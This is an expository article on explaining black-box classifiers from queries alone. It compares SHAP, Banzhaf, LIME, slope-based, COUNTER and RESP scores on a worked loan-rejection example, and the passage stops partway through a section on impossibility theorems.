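# Explaining a black-box classifier from its inputs and outputs: what feature-relevance scores can and cannot recover

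## The setting: a classifier that can be queried but not opened

A classifier is a program that uses a description of a case to assign it to one of several classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "reject", or a network connection to "attack" or "normal". The people its decisions affect often cannot find out how it works. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, give two reasons: the law on proprietary technology hides some classifiers, and others are so complicated that their own designers struggle to explain them. In both cases, it may still be possible to run the classifier and see its outputs.

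Feature-relevance scores are an attempt to explain a classifier from its inputs and outputs alone. For a given input, they assign each feature, such as an applicant's income or age, a number for how much it mattered to the output. The best known is the SHAP score, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The 2017 paper behind it had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a passage quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026). They argue that SHAP scores can mislead, and that the main conclusions of the many publications built on them need reassessment. How far they are right depends on what one wants a score to recover and what information is available to the person computing it.

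### Classifiers and oracles

A feature is one item in the description of a case, and its feature domain is the set of values it can take, such as 0 and 1 for a yes/no flag or whole numbers up to about 120 for an age. An input gives one value for each feature. A label is the name of a class, and a classifier is a function f from inputs to labels. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, use 0 for the good outcome and 1 for the bad one, so f(x) = 1 means the bank refuses the loan.

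An oracle is a classifier that one can use only by submitting inputs and observing outputs. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) defines "black box" the same way, as a model whose architecture and weights the user cannot access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare such access to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its components.

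A label-only oracle returns only the chosen class, while an oracle with probability output returns a number for each class. If a bank rejects everyone whose estimated risk is above 0.5, a label-only oracle returns the same class for applicants at 0.51 and 0.99. Authors disagree on whether an oracle that returns more than labels still counts as a black box. Bertossi and colleagues allow their black box to return any real number, whereas *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, and Cen and Alur also place log-probabilities a tier above black-box access. Repeated queries can be enough to reconstruct or approximate a model even when it returns only the class, according to 2016 work by Tramèr and others cited in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026).

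The other difference is who picks the inputs. An auditor with free choice can take a rejected applicant, change one value and query the classifier again. Someone with a fixed list of labelled inputs has to find a past applicant who happens to differ only in that value. Such pairs may be rare. Sliwinski and colleagues describe an earlier measure that depended on them and gave zero influence when applied to real data. They still designed their own scores to work from a fixed list, because they regard free querying as a strong assumption that requires access to the classifier and possibly answers about inputs that make no sense. In their example, which uses medical records of men and women, the classifier might have to classify pregnant men.

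Work on learning from queries predates the literature on explaining black-box classifiers. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied several types of query for learning an unknown concept, including the membership query, which asks whether a given item falls under the concept. In the 1990s, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik) queried a trained neural network to build a readable decision tree that approximates it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) measured the influence of features on models that an auditor might reach only through a programming interface. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2020) states the problem for scores most clearly. In its example, a client asks why the bank refused a loan, and whoever must answer has no access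 to the internal model, which the paper calls the "worst scenario".

### What may be unknown

The usual terms for degrees of access do not specify what is missing, and "grey-box" is the least clear. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) uses it to mean access to the model's internals but not its training data, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs and prompts but not the internals. Naming what is missing is safer. For feature-relevance scores, that could be the internal model, the population of inputs, or the feature domains.

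A score may need the internal model if it depends on a claim about every input. Checking such a claim by querying the classifier can take one query per input, and a classifier with thirty yes/no features has more than a billion inputs. A formula describing the classifier may settle the claim without those queries. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) divides explanation methods by whether they use knowledge of the classifier or only query it. Methods that start with enough knowledge are usually designed to give explanations with hard guarantees, while those that only query the classifier scale better but offer no such guarantees.

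El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, describe a run of a scoring method by its transcript, the list of queries with the model's replies. Once the input and any random draws are fixed, the transcript determines the score. Two classifiers that give the same replies to those queries therefore get the same scores, however much they differ on other inputs. Someone who can only query cannot distinguish a decision tree from a neural network that agrees with it on every input.

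People can also have partial knowledge of a black-box classifier. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (2022) gives the example of an author who submits a paper to a conference that judges significance, originality, clarity and anonymity, each as yes or no. She knows that a paper with all four is accepted, that a breach of anonymity means rejection, and that a paper at least as good on every criterion as an acceptable one is also acceptable. These rules determine the outcome for nine of the sixteen possible profiles without any queries. The other seven are undetermined, though the last rule means that learning the outcome for one can settle others.

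The population is the probability distribution of inputs over which a score is averaged, and a score may need it to distinguish common cases from rare ones. Bertossi and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, whom a US bank has refused a loan. Among millions of past customers, the clerk finds one who got the loan and matched Alice in everything except being born in Luxembourg. Birthplace accounts for the different outcomes, but it is a poor explanation for Alice's refusal, because the vast majority of customers who matched her in everything but birthplace were also refused. Bertossi and colleagues add that in practice only a sample of the population is available, such as the training data. Training data also cannot replace the oracle because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce many models that behave differently.

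Computing a score by replacing a feature's value requires knowing the feature's domain, the set of values it can take. Even when every value is within its feature's domain, the combination may be impossible, as in Bertossi's example of a client aged twenty or under with an overdraft above $50 million. An input is valid if its combination of values can occur in reality. An oracle will usually label an invalid input without any warning.

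### A rejected loan application

Suppose a bank's classifier reads four yes/no flags. D is 1 if the applicant has a recent default, H is 1 for high debt, L is 1 for low income, and P is 1 if the applicant's postcode is on a certain list. The classifier rejects anyone with a recent default, and anyone who has both high debt and low income. It ignores the postcode. If we write f = 1 for a rejection, then f = 1 exactly when D = 1 or H = L = 1.

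| D | H | L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (approve) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (approve) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (approve) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (reject) |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 (reject) |

Each line holds for both values of P, so the table covers all sixteen inputs, with ten rejections and six approvals. We assume all sixteen are valid. The bank rejects an applicant whose four flags are all 1. Sixteen queries would recover the whole table, so being unable to see inside the classifier doesn't matter in a case this small, and any remaining difficulty has another source.

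### Four meanings of "which features mattered?"

*Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a bank's client who asks "Why?" about a classifier's output. The client may want to know which features the classifier uses, which of them guarantee this output, which single change would alter it, or how to divide the credit for it among the features. The answers to these questions can differ even when there are only four binary features.

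A feature is used if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. D is used because an applicant with no flags set gets the loan, but the same applicant with D = 1 does not. H is used because adding high debt changes the output for an applicant with low income and no default. Likewise, L is used because adding low income changes the output for an applicant with high debt and no default. P is not used, because inputs that differ only in P always get the same label. Two well-chosen queries are enough to prove that a feature is used, but without further knowledge, proving that P is not used takes all sixteen, since the postcode might affect the output for any input left out.

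An unused feature can still correlate with the outcome. If people in the listed postcodes default more often, the bank will reject more of them, even though f does not use P. This indirect influence depends on the population as much as on the classifier. Adler and colleagues set out to measure it, and report finding it for attributes that the model does not use.

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and from which no member can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Formally, a set of features S guarantees the output for an applicant x if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. The rejected applicant has two abductive explanations, {D} and {H, L}. A recent default (D) always leads to rejection. High debt (H) and low income (L) together do too, but an applicant with only one of them may be approved.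 An abductive explanation need not have the fewest possible members. *ExplAIner* (2026) calls those that do minimum abductive explanations, and here only {D} qualifies.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the standard way to find one such set, which is to start from all the features, try removing them one at a time, and put a feature back if the guarantee fails without it. The applicant's result depends on the order, since removing D first leads to {H, L} and removing H or L first leads to {D}. A logic solver can check each removal if the internal model is available, but with only an oracle, each check requires querying the inputs that still fit, which is eight inputs for {D}. The guarantee also covers only the class, so two applicants who fit the same explanation can get the same label with very different confidence. Only an oracle that outputs probabilities would reveal that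 difference.

A feature is logically relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of that output. For this applicant, D, H and L are logically relevant and P is not, which matches the list of used features. The two lists can differ for other applicants. If an applicant has a default but neither high debt nor low income, the only abductive explanation is {D}, so H and L are irrelevant to that rejection even though the classifier uses them.

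When only a fixed sample of inputs is available, an explanation can name a feature the classifier ignores. Létoffé and colleagues also define abductive explanations relative to a sample, where the guarantee has to hold only for the inputs in it. Suppose the classifier ignores P, and the sample contains the rejected applicant and two approved ones, both from unlisted postcodes. The rejected applicant is the only one with P = 1, so {P} counts as an abductive explanation of the rejection.

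No single change would have got the applicant the loan. Without the default, high debt and low income still lead to rejection, and with lower debt or a higher income, the default still does. Four queries establish this, one for each flag. The smallest changes that work are to D and H together, or to D and L together. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) treats why the input did *not* get another class as a separate question, and calls the answer a contrastive explanation. Each contrastive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one member of every abductive explanation, and the reverse also holds. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. Here the abductive explanations are {D} and {H, L}, and the only minimal sets that contain a member of each are {D, H} and {D, L}.

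Inspecting the truth table answers three of the four questions, but not how to divide the credit. D suffices alone, while H and L suffice only together. Whether D should therefore get half the credit, two thirds or all of it depends on the rule for sharing. The SHAP, COUNTER and RESP scores are three such rules, and a number that one of them assigns need not match the answer to any of the other three questions.

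## How the scores are defined and computed

A feature-relevance score comes from running a classifier on altered copies of one input. Scores differ in which copies they use and how they weight the outputs. For the rejected loan applicant, we can compute exact scores because the input has only four yes/no flags. The applicant's input is x = (1, 1, 1, 1), in the order D, H, L, P. Suppose each flag in the population is 0 or 1 with probability one half, independently of the others. Then all sixteen inputs are equally likely, and the bank rejects 10/16 = 5/8 of applicants.

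### The Shapley value and the SHAP score

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. A game here is a function v that gives a payoff v(S) for every set S of players. Imagine that the players join one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the change in payoff on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. With n players, the members of S and nobody else come before player i in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders, which gives the formula

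φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i.

To explain a classifier, one treats the features as the players. That requires a payoff for each set of features, in other words an output for an input with some of its values missing, and most classifiers cannot process such an input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the expected output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest are random:

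v(S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S ].

The SHAP scores are the Shapley values of this payoff. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an earlier method that also divided the gap between a prediction and the expected output among the feature values.

In the loan example, v(S) is the probability of rejection for someone who shares the applicant's values on S.

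| Flags fixed at 1 | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| H only, or L only | 3/4 |
| H and L | 1 |
| any set that includes D | 1 |

Fixing P as well changes none of these numbers, so P scores 0 and only the order of the other three flags matters. D comes first in two of the six possible orders and raises the payoff by 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. It comes second in two, after H or L, and adds 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. In the last two it follows both H and L and adds nothing. D's score is the average, (3/8 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 5/24.

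H adds 3/4 − 5/8 = 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, and 1/4 in the one order where it follows L but precedes D. In the other three orders it adds nothing. Its score is therefore (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4)/6 = 2/24, and L gets the same. The three scores add up to 9/24 = 3/8. This equals 1 − 5/8, the gap between this applicant's output and the average output, which SHAP divides among the features.

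A SHAP score can also be negative. If an applicant has a recent default but neither high debt nor low income, H and L each get −1/24, because the absence of either one lowers the chance of rejection below average. D gets 11/24, so the total is again 3/8.

Someone who can only query the classifier can estimate the scores by sampling. In each round, they draw an input from the population and a random order of the features. They switch the input's features to the applicant's values in that order, query the classifier after each switch, and credit each feature with the change in output when it is switched. Suppose the drawn input has high debt and no other flag, and the order is L, D, H, P. Setting L to 1 then turns an approval into a rejection, so L gets 1 in that round and the other flags get 0. Each feature's average credit over many rounds converges to its SHAP score, and the variance of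 that average is inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

This procedure needs only the classifier's labels, because an average of zeros and ones estimates a probability. Exact calculation is harder because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. The sampling procedure relies on the features being independent. If they are correlated, mixing two people's values estimates the marginal SHAP score, which can differ from the conditional score in the formula.

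### Changing the reference input

The score of 5/24 for D compares the applicant with the whole population. A bank could instead compare the applicant with one other person, whose record, called the reference input, supplies the missing values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls these scores Baseline Shapley. The payoff v(S) is now the output for an input with the applicant's values on S and the reference values everywhere else, so computing each payoff takes one query and doesn't require a population.

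If the reference has all four flags at 0, the payoff is 1 when S contains D or both H and L, and 0 otherwise. D raises the payoff from 0 to 1 unless both H and L come before it. This happens in four of the six orders, so D scores 2/3. H raises the payoff only in the order L, H, D, so it scores 1/6, and so does L. The scores add up to 1, the difference between a rejection and an approval. With the same classifier and applicant, changing the reference has raised the ratio of D's score to H's from 2.5 to 4.

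Other references give other answers.

| Reference | D | H | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no default, high debt or low income | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| high debt only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| low income only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| anyone the bank rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference already has high debt, H cannot account for any difference between the two people. If the bank also rejects the reference, the two outputs are the same, so the scores have no difference to divide. In this example, the bank also rejects every mixture of the two inputs.

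The SHAP scores can also be computed from these numbers. D, H and L have eight equally likely combinations, of which five lead to rejection. Averaging D's score over all eight gives its SHAP score, (2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/8 = 5/24. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that this average equals the SHAP score whenever the features are independent. The SHAP scores are low here partly because the bank rejects most people in the comparison group.

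The choice of reference can serve a practical purpose. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that only the features the applicant can change receive credit. If this applicant cannot reduce the debt, that reference would be the one with high debt only, and D and L would get half each. They concede that there may be no compelling reason to prefer one reference, and in that case recommend averaging over many. Sarpong and Commey treat the different answers as equally valid because each belongs to a different comparison. A score is therefore incomplete without its reference.

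### What the axioms establish

The Shapley value is the only rule for sharing a payoff that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the payoff of the full set of players, with the empty set's payoff set to zero. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every set. The null-player axiom requires a share of zero for a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires each player's share in a sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

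The proof of uniqueness is short, and the loan example illustrates it. Let u(T) be the game whose payoff is 1 when all members of T are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in every game, and only one rule can satisfy all four axioms. With the all-zero reference, the loan payoff is u({D}) + u({H, L}) − u({D, H, L}), so D gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and H gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

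Lundberg and Lee state a version of the theorem for explanations, with three conditions. Local accuracy requires the scores and a base value to add up to the output. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to score 0. Consistency means that a feature's score cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set. The theorem also needs symmetry, though they argued that the other conditions made it redundant. Without symmetry, a rule that always adds the features in one fixed order also meets the three conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that for the product of three features, all equal to 1, such a rule gives all the credit to the last feature, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third. In the loan example, the fixed order H, L, D would give 1/8 to H, 1/4 to L and 0 to D. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*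 (van Batenburg, 2025) restores the symmetry condition and proves the theorem with it.

Even the corrected theorem takes the payoff as given, so it gives no reason to prefer 5/24 for D over 2/3, since both are Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of payoffs makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is too harsh, because the mathematics is sound for each payoff, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem as proof that their particular scores are correct. The axioms also apply to the payoff rather than the classifier. If features are correlated, knowing a feature that the classifier ignores can change the expected output, so that feature is no longer a null player.

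Jialai She (2025) raises a different objection in *Beyond Additivity*: users rarely check whether the axioms suit their payoff, and a sum of separate contributions may describe it badly. The loan example has this problem on a small scale. Adding the SHAP scores of H and L to the average output gives 5/8 + 2/24 + 2/24 = 19/24, but someone with both high debt and low income is certain to be rejected. The theorem guarantees a correct sum only for the full set of features.

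### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which originated in the study of voting power, averages the same changes in payoff but gives every set equal weight:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The Shapley value, by contrast, gives equal weight to every set size. With the population payoff, the Banzhaf value of D is 7/32, the average of its contributions to the empty set, {H}, {L} and {H, L}, which are 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The contributions of H to the empty set, {D}, {L} and {D, L} are 1/8, 0, 1/4 and 0, so its value is 3/32. The value of L is also 3/32, and that of P is 0. One can estimate a feature's Banzhaf value from queries by tossing a coin for each of the other features to decide whether it keeps the applicant's value, filling the gaps from a random member of the population, and querying the classifier with and without the applicant's value for the feature in question.

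The four values add up to 13/32, slightly more than the 12/32 that separates the applicant from the average, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency. It does satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom. *Kernel Banzhaf*, a 2024 paper on estimating these values, nevertheless describes them as widely used in feature attribution. Whether the total matters depends on how people use the model's output. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) quotes the argument that efficiency is desirable when the output is used as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label.

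The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. Suppose the bank's explanation treats debt and income as a single item, "finances", which is either known or unknown as a whole. Its Banzhaf value is 3/32 + 3/32 = 3/16. Its Shapley value is also 3/16, which is more than the 4/24 = 1/6 that H and L had together. The SHAP score of D falls from 5/24 to 3/16, so D now ties with the merged item, although it scored more than H and L together before the merger. Scores for different groupings belong to different games, and Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing them directly in *Dimensions of Power*.

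### Local linear fits

Another way to explain a classifier is to find a linear formula that imitates it near the input, since linear formulas are easy to read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME describes each altered copy z of the input by a string of ones and zeros, which show whether each component of the original input, such as a word in a text, is present (1) or absent (0).

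1. Draw how many components to keep, and then which ones, uniformly at random. Repeat this many times.
2. Query the classifier on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula g(z) = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ that keeps the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², small while using at most K components.

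The coefficients a₁ to aₙ are the scores. The output f(z) may be a class probability or just a yes/no label. In one example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right for 94% of held-out posts. But LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject, which showed that the classifier would probably fail on other texts.

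For the loan applicant, we can query all sixteen inputs instead of sampling. We first weight them equally and keep all four features. Because each flag is 1 in exactly half of the inputs and the flags vary independently, each coefficient is the average output with the flag at 1 minus the average with it at 0. This gives 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 for D, 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 for both H and L, and 0 for P. The constant a₀ is also 0.

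This formula fits the classifier only moderately well. It gives 5/4 for the applicant, although the classifier's output never exceeds 1. For someone with high debt and low income but no default, it gives 1/2, halfway between approval and rejection, although the classifier always rejects such people. A linear formula cannot express that H and L count only together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly nonlinear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

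The coefficients 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0 are also Banzhaf values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves a 1992 result by Hammer and Holzman that the coefficients of the unweighted linear fit over all sets of features are the Banzhaf values. In this fit a missing flag is 0, so the coefficients are the Banzhaf values of the payoff with the all-zero reference. The earlier Banzhaf values, 7/32 and 3/32, come from applying the same rule to the population payoff.

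Weighting changes the scores. If d² is the number of changed flags and σ is set so that each change halves an input's weight, the scores become 5/9 for D and 2/9 each for H and L. If each change divides the weight by ten, they are about 0.17 for D and 0.08 each for H and L. As σ approaches 0, all three scores approach 0, because changing any single flag leaves this applicant's label the same. "Local" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses σ, and that choice could give D almost any score between 0 and 3/4.

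Lundberg and Lee found that one particular choice of weights makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. With four features the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for one, two and three features. For none and all four the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the payoff exactly at both ends. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the applicant, whereas these treat a copy that keeps one feature like a copy that keeps three. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of sets. In their experiments it needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders did for similar accuracy.

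### Slopes estimated from queries

For a feature that varies continuously, such as income in dollars, one can ask how quickly the output changes as the feature changes slightly. That rate is the slope, or gradient. Software can calculate it directly from the internals of a neural network, but queries also suffice for an estimate. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, draw random points around the input, query each, and average the outputs with weights that depend on the direction and size of each displacement. If the points z₁ to zₘ come from a normal distribution centred on x with standard deviation σ, the estimate is

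(1/m) × Σ f(zⱼ) × (zⱼ − x) / σ².

The displacements average to zero if the output is the same everywhere near x, but if the output tends to be higher on one side of x, the terms don't cancel and the average shows a slope.

The second case is the normal one for a label-only oracle. Suppose the bank replaces H and L with a single number, the ratio of debt to income, and rejects anyone without a default whose ratio is above 0.4. For these applicants, the label steps from 0 (approved) to 1 (rejected) at 0.4, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined. For an applicant at 0.6 with σ = 0.05, the step is four standard deviations away, nearly every query returns 1, and the estimate is about 0.003. With σ = 0.2, about one query in six returns 0 and the estimate is about 1.2. The method estimates the slope of a blurred version of the step, so the larger number reflects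 the width of the sampling as much as the classifier.

Probability output helps, but it can also have flat stretches. Cai and Wunder use the example of an S-shaped curve that depends on only one feature. Far along the curve, the output barely changes, so the feature gets a score near zero even though it completely determines the output. To address this, they choose a reference input and estimate the slope at several points on the straight line from the reference to x. For each feature, they average these estimates and multiply by the difference between the two inputs in that feature. With enough queries, the scores add up to the difference in output between x and the reference. This is a query-based version of Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method that averages exact slopes along such a line.

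The remedy can also work for labels, as long as the slope estimates are blurred. In the debt example, a line from a ratio of 0.2 to 0.6 crosses the step, and with σ = 0.05 the method recovers almost all of the change of 1. Exact slopes along that line would add up to 0.

The loan flags are 0 or 1, so the classifier has no slopes with respect to them. Suppose an oracle also accepts fractions d, h and l and returns d + hl − dhl, the probability of rejection if each flag is independently 1 with the given probability. This formula agrees with the classifier on all sixteen inputs. Its slopes are 1 − hl for D, l(1 − d) for H and h(1 − d) for L. At the applicant's input they are all 0. Halfway between the all-zero reference and the applicant they are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, the values from the unweighted linear fit. Their averages over the whole line are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the Shapley values for that reference.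 In this example, all three methods therefore give slopes of the same function, either at one point or averaged along the line.

The agreement depends on that surface, since another oracle could have the same outputs at whole flag values but different slopes between them. Integrated slopes do not equal Shapley values in general. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate 180 and 36 by Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 by Baseline Shapley. Both pairs add up to 216, and both methods satisfy the four basic axioms. Infinitely many methods satisfy these axioms when features are continuous, so choosing between them requires further axioms.

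### COUNTER and RESP

An applicant may care less about dividing credit than about what would have changed the decision. The COUNTER score measures the expected effect of redrawing one feature while all the others keep their values:

COUNTER(x, i) = f(x) − E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on every feature except i ].

With independent features, the expected value is the sum of the outputs for each possible value of feature i, each weighted by the probability of that value. An oracle can supply these outputs with one query per alternative value, so four queries are enough for the loan applicant. No single change reverses this applicant's rejection, so COUNTER is 0 for every feature. An applicant whose only flag is the default would get 1/2 for D, because redrawing D removes the default with probability 1/2, which reverses the rejection.

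Bertossi and colleagues relate COUNTER to SHAP by grouping the terms of the SHAP sum into levels by the size of S. The top level contains only the set of all other features, which has a weight of 1/n, so this level equals COUNTER/n. For D in the loan example, the levels for sets of zero, one, two and three other features are 9/96, 7/96, 4/96 and 0, which add up to 20/96 = 5/24. The last level is COUNTER/4, so D's positive SHAP score comes entirely from the levels where some of the applicant's other features are unknown.

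In game theory, a score computed only from this top level is called a leave-one-out index. Naudot and colleagues show that such an index can be zero for every player even when the game is not trivial. This cannot happen if every additional player strictly raises the payoff, but it can happen for any decision with two independent sufficient grounds. This applicant's rejection has two such grounds, and the applicant's scores are all zero.

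The RESP score addresses this by allowing other features to change first. It builds on causal responsibility, which treats something as a cause if changing it would alter the outcome after certain other changes, and assigns it less responsibility the more of those other changes are needed. In an example by Bertossi and colleagues, Alice is 30 and the bank has refused her a loan. Clearing the recent inquiries from her credit record would not reverse the decision, but it would if she were five years older. The inquiries are therefore a cause of the refusal, with the change in her age as the contingency.

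Formally, a contingency is a set Γ of other features together with new values w for them. Changing x in this way gives an input x′, and the contingency is admissible only if f(x′) = f(x). The score for feature i under this contingency is

[ f(x′) − E( f(X) | X agrees with x′ on every feature except i ) ] / (1 + |Γ|).

The search for RESP starts with the empty contingency, for which the formula reduces to COUNTER. If the result is 0, the search goes through all contingencies of size one, then size two, and so on, stopping at the first size that gives a nonzero score. RESP is the largest score at that size, or 0 if no contingency gives a nonzero score.

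For D, the empty contingency gives 0. Setting H to 0 is an admissible contingency, because the bank still rejects the applicant for the default. Redrawing D then removes the default half the time, and the applicant gets the loan, since low income alone doesn't lead to rejection. The expected change is 1/2, and dividing by 1 + 1 gives a score of 1/4. For H, the contingency is to remove the default. High debt and low income still lead to rejection, and redrawing H reverses it half the time, so the score is again 1/4. L also gets 1/4 by the same argument. P gets 0 because the postcode doesn't affect the decision under any contingency.

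Bertossi also uses a simpler version that leaves out the expected value. The score is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is the smallest contingency after which some new value of the feature reverses the output. For D, H and L that gives 1/2 instead of 1/4. Bertossi and Reyes (2021), in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*, apply it to a classifier that decides from the weather whether to play tennis. On a hot, rainy day with normal humidity and weak wind, the answer is yes. Raising only the humidity changes the answer to no, so humidity has a responsibility of 1. They consider this version better suited to yes/no features than to features with many values, where the score is the same whether one rare value or nearly every value would reverse the output. Numbers published as "RESP" may follow either definition.

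### The values side by side

The table lists the rejected applicant's scores and the question each score is designed to answer. "Population" means that missing values come from the uniform population, and "zero reference" means that they are 0.

| Score | D | H | L | P | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, population | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 | 0 | dividing the credit |
| Shapley, zero reference | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | dividing the credit |
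| Banzhaf, population | 7/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 0 | dividing the credit, with no fixed total |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | which features the classifier uses, over the inputs in the fit |
| Slope at the applicant's input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | which single change would alter the output, for small changes |
| Integrated slope, zero reference | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | dividing the credit |
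| COUNTER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | which single change would alter the output |
| RESP | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | which change would alter the output, after others if necessary |

The slope rows use the formula d + hl − dhl because the flags themselves have no slopes. None of the scores is designed to identify which features guarantee the output. RESP gives D the same score as H and L, although only D guarantees rejection by itself. This is correct under RESP's definition, because reversing the decision requires changing D and one of the other two.

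The postcode, P, scores 0 throughout because the classifier ignores it. The default, D, also scores 0 under COUNTER, although the classifier uses it and it guarantees this rejection. A reader who sees only the COUNTER scores therefore cannot tell which of the two features the classifier uses.

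## Proofs about complete access: what a score leaves out

For the rejected loan applicant, COUNTER gives the default and the postcode the same score. We computed that score from all sixteen outputs, so more queries would not help. Researchers have proved that SHAP scores have similar gaps. Their proofs assume that whoever computes the scores can query every input, knows the population and makes no sampling error, so any failure lies in the score itself. Some of the proofs concern how the output changes near the input, and others which features guarantee the output.

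### Same score, different behaviour near the input

An applicant may want to know whether a little less debt would help. The answer depends on how the output changes when one feature moves by at most a distance δ and the others keep their values, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call counterfactual model behaviour in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that no score in a large class reliably reveals this behaviour.

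The proof covers the class of scores that are complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom applied to a classifier. It means that the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between this output and the population's average output. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), feature j must get the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Marginal SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, though conditional and marginal SHAP agree when the features are independent.

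If the output depends on only one feature, the two properties require that feature's score to be the whole gap, f(x) − E[f(X)], and every other feature's score to be 0.

Suppose an oracle returns a probability of rejection that depends only on an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the population. One applicant has a ratio of 0.5 and could change it by up to 0.1. The table describes three possible oracles. Each oracle's output is linear between the listed points.

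| Near the applicant | At 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 1 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| falling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

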